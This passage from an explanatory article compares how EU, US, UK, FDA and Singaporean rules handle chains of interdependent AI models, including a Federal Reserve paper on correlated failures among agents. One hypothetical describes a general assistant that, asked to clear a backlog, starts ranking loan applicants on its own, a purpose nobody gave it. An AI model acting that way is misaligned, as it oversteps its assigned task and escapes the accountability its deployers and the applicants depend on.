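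Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect future inputs. This would cover a credit model that updates itself every night from its own decisions. It applies less clearly to the lender's collections model, which distorts the training data of a separate credit model. The team that trains the credit model would still have to meet the Act's general requirements for training data.

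The Commission plans to publish guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, as well as a voluntary template for monitoring, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until these are published, companies have to draw their own conclusions about most of the cases above.

### Bank supervisors look at models together

Bank supervisors have long dealt with models that depend on each other. In the United States, the main document was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued in 2011. It told banks to consider the combined risk from all their models as well as the risk from each one.

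The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. It still treats interactions and dependencies among models as part of aggregate risk, along with shared assumptions, data or methods that could make several models fail together. It also warns that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

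This makes the bank responsible for the risks of the models it uses, including those it buys. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code or training data, but the bank should still monitor whether the model is accurate and suits its purpose. If the lender were a large American bank, it would be responsible for the risks of the document model even though a vendor supplies it.

The guidance is less definite about reassessment, and it does not require a bank to revalidate every model downstream of a change. The timing of validation depends partly on how often and how extensively models change. Monitoring should consider changes in a bank's products, clients, data and markets, so it should clearly take in a campaign that attracts people with irregular earnings. An upstream update also counts, because it can alter the quality of a model's inputs.

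The guidance also covers little of the lender's chain. Its definition of a model excludes rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which probably excludes the lender's referral rule. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly. If the document model were built on a generative language model, only the credit model would remain in scope. The referral rule and the document model are the components that would let forgeries through when the vendor changed its scores.

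The Federal Reserve adds that banks should use their own risk management to decide the controls for tools outside the guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker criticised this for leaving many questions about AI agents to the banks. More rules or advice may follow. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued the same guidance to the national banks it supervises, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

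Supervisors also cannot enforce the guidance directly. It says they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance should matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, so a small lender could have the same chain and the same faults without receiving much attention.

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has set expectations since May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should keep a model inventory that helps identify dependencies between models. When they use a model from an outside supplier, they should validate their own use of it and monitor its results.

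SS1/23 has a wider scope. Banks should consider applying parts of their model-risk procedures to complex decision rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules are not models. A three-line referral rule is hardly complex, but a British bank would have good reason to include it because it determines which forgeries a person sees. Like the American guidance, however, SS1/23 does not automatically require downstream revalidation after every upstream update.

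### Plans for changing a medical device

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

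The FDA expects the assessment of a change to consider how it affects other functions of the same device. This is useful if one device contains a chain of models. For instance, an update to the model that cleans up an image might impair the model that looks for tumours in it, and the manufacturer would have to consider that effect before making the update.

The plan does not cover other manufacturers' products. In Scotland, new software on mammography machines made an unchanged AI system recommend far more women for further tests. If this had happened in an American hospital, a plan that described changes to the AI's threshold might have let its maker adjust it quickly. But the plan could not have required the machines' maker to warn anyone or to test the new software with the AI.

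A company can still use a plan to prepare for some upstream changes. The maker of a diagnostic model, for example, could describe how it would adapt the model to images from a new machine, which data it would use and what results it would accept. It could then respond quickly and lawfully when the machine changes, but it would still have to find out about the change.

An authorised plan can even worsen the problem of changing inputs downstream, because the easier it is for upstream companies to update, the more often those inputs will change. In Schnurr's hospital, the first vendor's update needed no new assessment because the vendor had planned the recalibration in advance.

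### Agents that act together

Rules based on a system's intended purpose fit AI agents poorly. Suppose the lender gives its staff a general assistant that can search files and send messages. When asked to clear a backlog, it starts ranking loan applicants, though nobody chose it for that use. Under the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk before. Schnurr points out that this rule assumes somebody decided on the purpose, but an agent may take on a new purpose by itself.

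General-purpose systems also lack a first conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a change with. The European Commission's draft addresses part of this problem. Under the draft, a product may count as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising encourages them.

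The draft also extends the rule on combined systems to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The four agents that turned "probably permanent" into a permanent contract would count as one system when they decide on a loan. Their provider would have to consider the final recommendation, not just whether each agent summarised its input well.

Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to test agents together as well as individually, because some problems arise only when agents interact. It does not specify when a change to one agent should lead an organisation to repeat the joint tests.

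Two Federal Reserve economists have examined a larger version of the problem, in which many firms' agents run on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, present this as preliminary research and their own view, not as Federal Reserve policy. They begin with a single agent, whose expected harm they write as

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius,

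where the blast radius is how much the action can affect. This copies the formula with which banks estimate losses on a loan. They then ask what happens when a large group of such agents has a fault in common.

Suppose 100 agents each fail on 1 percent of days. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. Now suppose half of each agent's failures come from a fault in the shared model, which stops all the agents at once. Each agent still fails on about 1 percent of days, so tests of individual agents show no difference, but all 100 now fail together on about two days a year.

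Adding agents does not remove the danger of a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee measure this danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If a very large group of agents failed independently, only about 1 percent of them would fail even on the worst 1 percent of days. With the shared fault, an average of about half would fail on those days, because all of them would fail on half of those days and very few on the rest. Nagaraj and Lee call this lower limit on the danger a floor. They find that dividing the agents into separate groups can limit the spread of faults between groups, but does not remove a fault that all the agents already have.

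The paper concludes that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one AI model before problems occur, because monitoring cannot reduce the risk below a certain level. The argument rests on a mathematical model, and the paper stresses that its numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet fitted the model to real data. The strongest form of the conclusion also assumes that no review can intercept an irreversible action. That assumption may fail for a chain that holds payments overnight, since a reviewer could stop them before they are sent.

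Using several providers may also help less than the mathematics suggests. It would protect the financial system from a bad update at one company, but some shared risk would remain because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Should regulators require tests of whole chains?

The argument for assessing whole chains is that a component's test result holds only for the kind of inputs used in the test. If the result is still legally accepted after the inputs change, each company can prove that its own part complies even if the chain harms people.

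Critics reply that a duty to assess everything connected to everything else would be impossible to fulfil, because a chain has no natural boundary. The lender's document model may rely on a language model, which in turn relies on a supplier of training data. Downstream, marketing and debt collection use the results.

A regulator could instead start from a decision about a person and include every component that materially influences it. For a loan, this would cover the document model, the credit model and the referral rule, but not the marketing team. The Commission's draft already uses a similar approach for classification. This approach would still miss loops, such as when debt collection affects borrowers' records, which then affect the next credit model, so the lender would need monitoring as well.

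Another objection is that nobody owns the whole chain. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes how responsibility is spread across many companies, each of which can see only part of the chain. The paper calls the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon".

Bank supervisors avoid the problem by holding the bank responsible for the models it uses, whoever built them. This works reasonably well for a lender, which makes the final decision and can delay an update or change its own threshold. The same approach is harder on a hospital that uses four vendors' products and can't alter any of them. If the hospital finds a fault, its only remedy may be to switch off a useful system.

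A better rule would divide the duties according to what each party can do. The upstream vendor would have to announce every change in its outputs and keep the old version available for a while. The organisation that uses the chain would have to compare the chain's final decisions under the old and new versions before switching. Each duty achieves little without the other, because customers cannot test an update they haven't been told about, and the vendor does not know what thresholds they use.

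Protecting trade secrets need not prevent the lender from comparing two versions of the document model. The lender only needs to send payslips to both and observe the outputs, which doesn't require the code or training data. Investigating the cause of a fault can require more information, but the AI Act protects confidential business information when companies have to cooperate. The hospital also faces a practical obstacle because it would need test copies of all four products, and the vendors may compete with each other.

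Cost is the most serious objection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor has 300 customers and releases four updates a year. If every customer had to do a full reassessment costing 20,000 euros for each update, the total would be 24 million euros a year. Many customers would put off updates to save money, and some would keep a worse model as a result. Schnurr fears this effect and wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. The concern is reasonable regardless of its source, a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper states that these companies bear no responsibility for its content.

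Instead of requiring a full reassessment after each upstream change, a regulator could require a short end-to-end replay, and a fuller assessment only if too many final decisions get worse. If a replay costs 500 euros, the same 1,200 tests would cost 600,000 euros a year. A short replay would probably miss rare harms, so the regulator would still have to decide which chains are dangerous enough to need a full reassessment every time.
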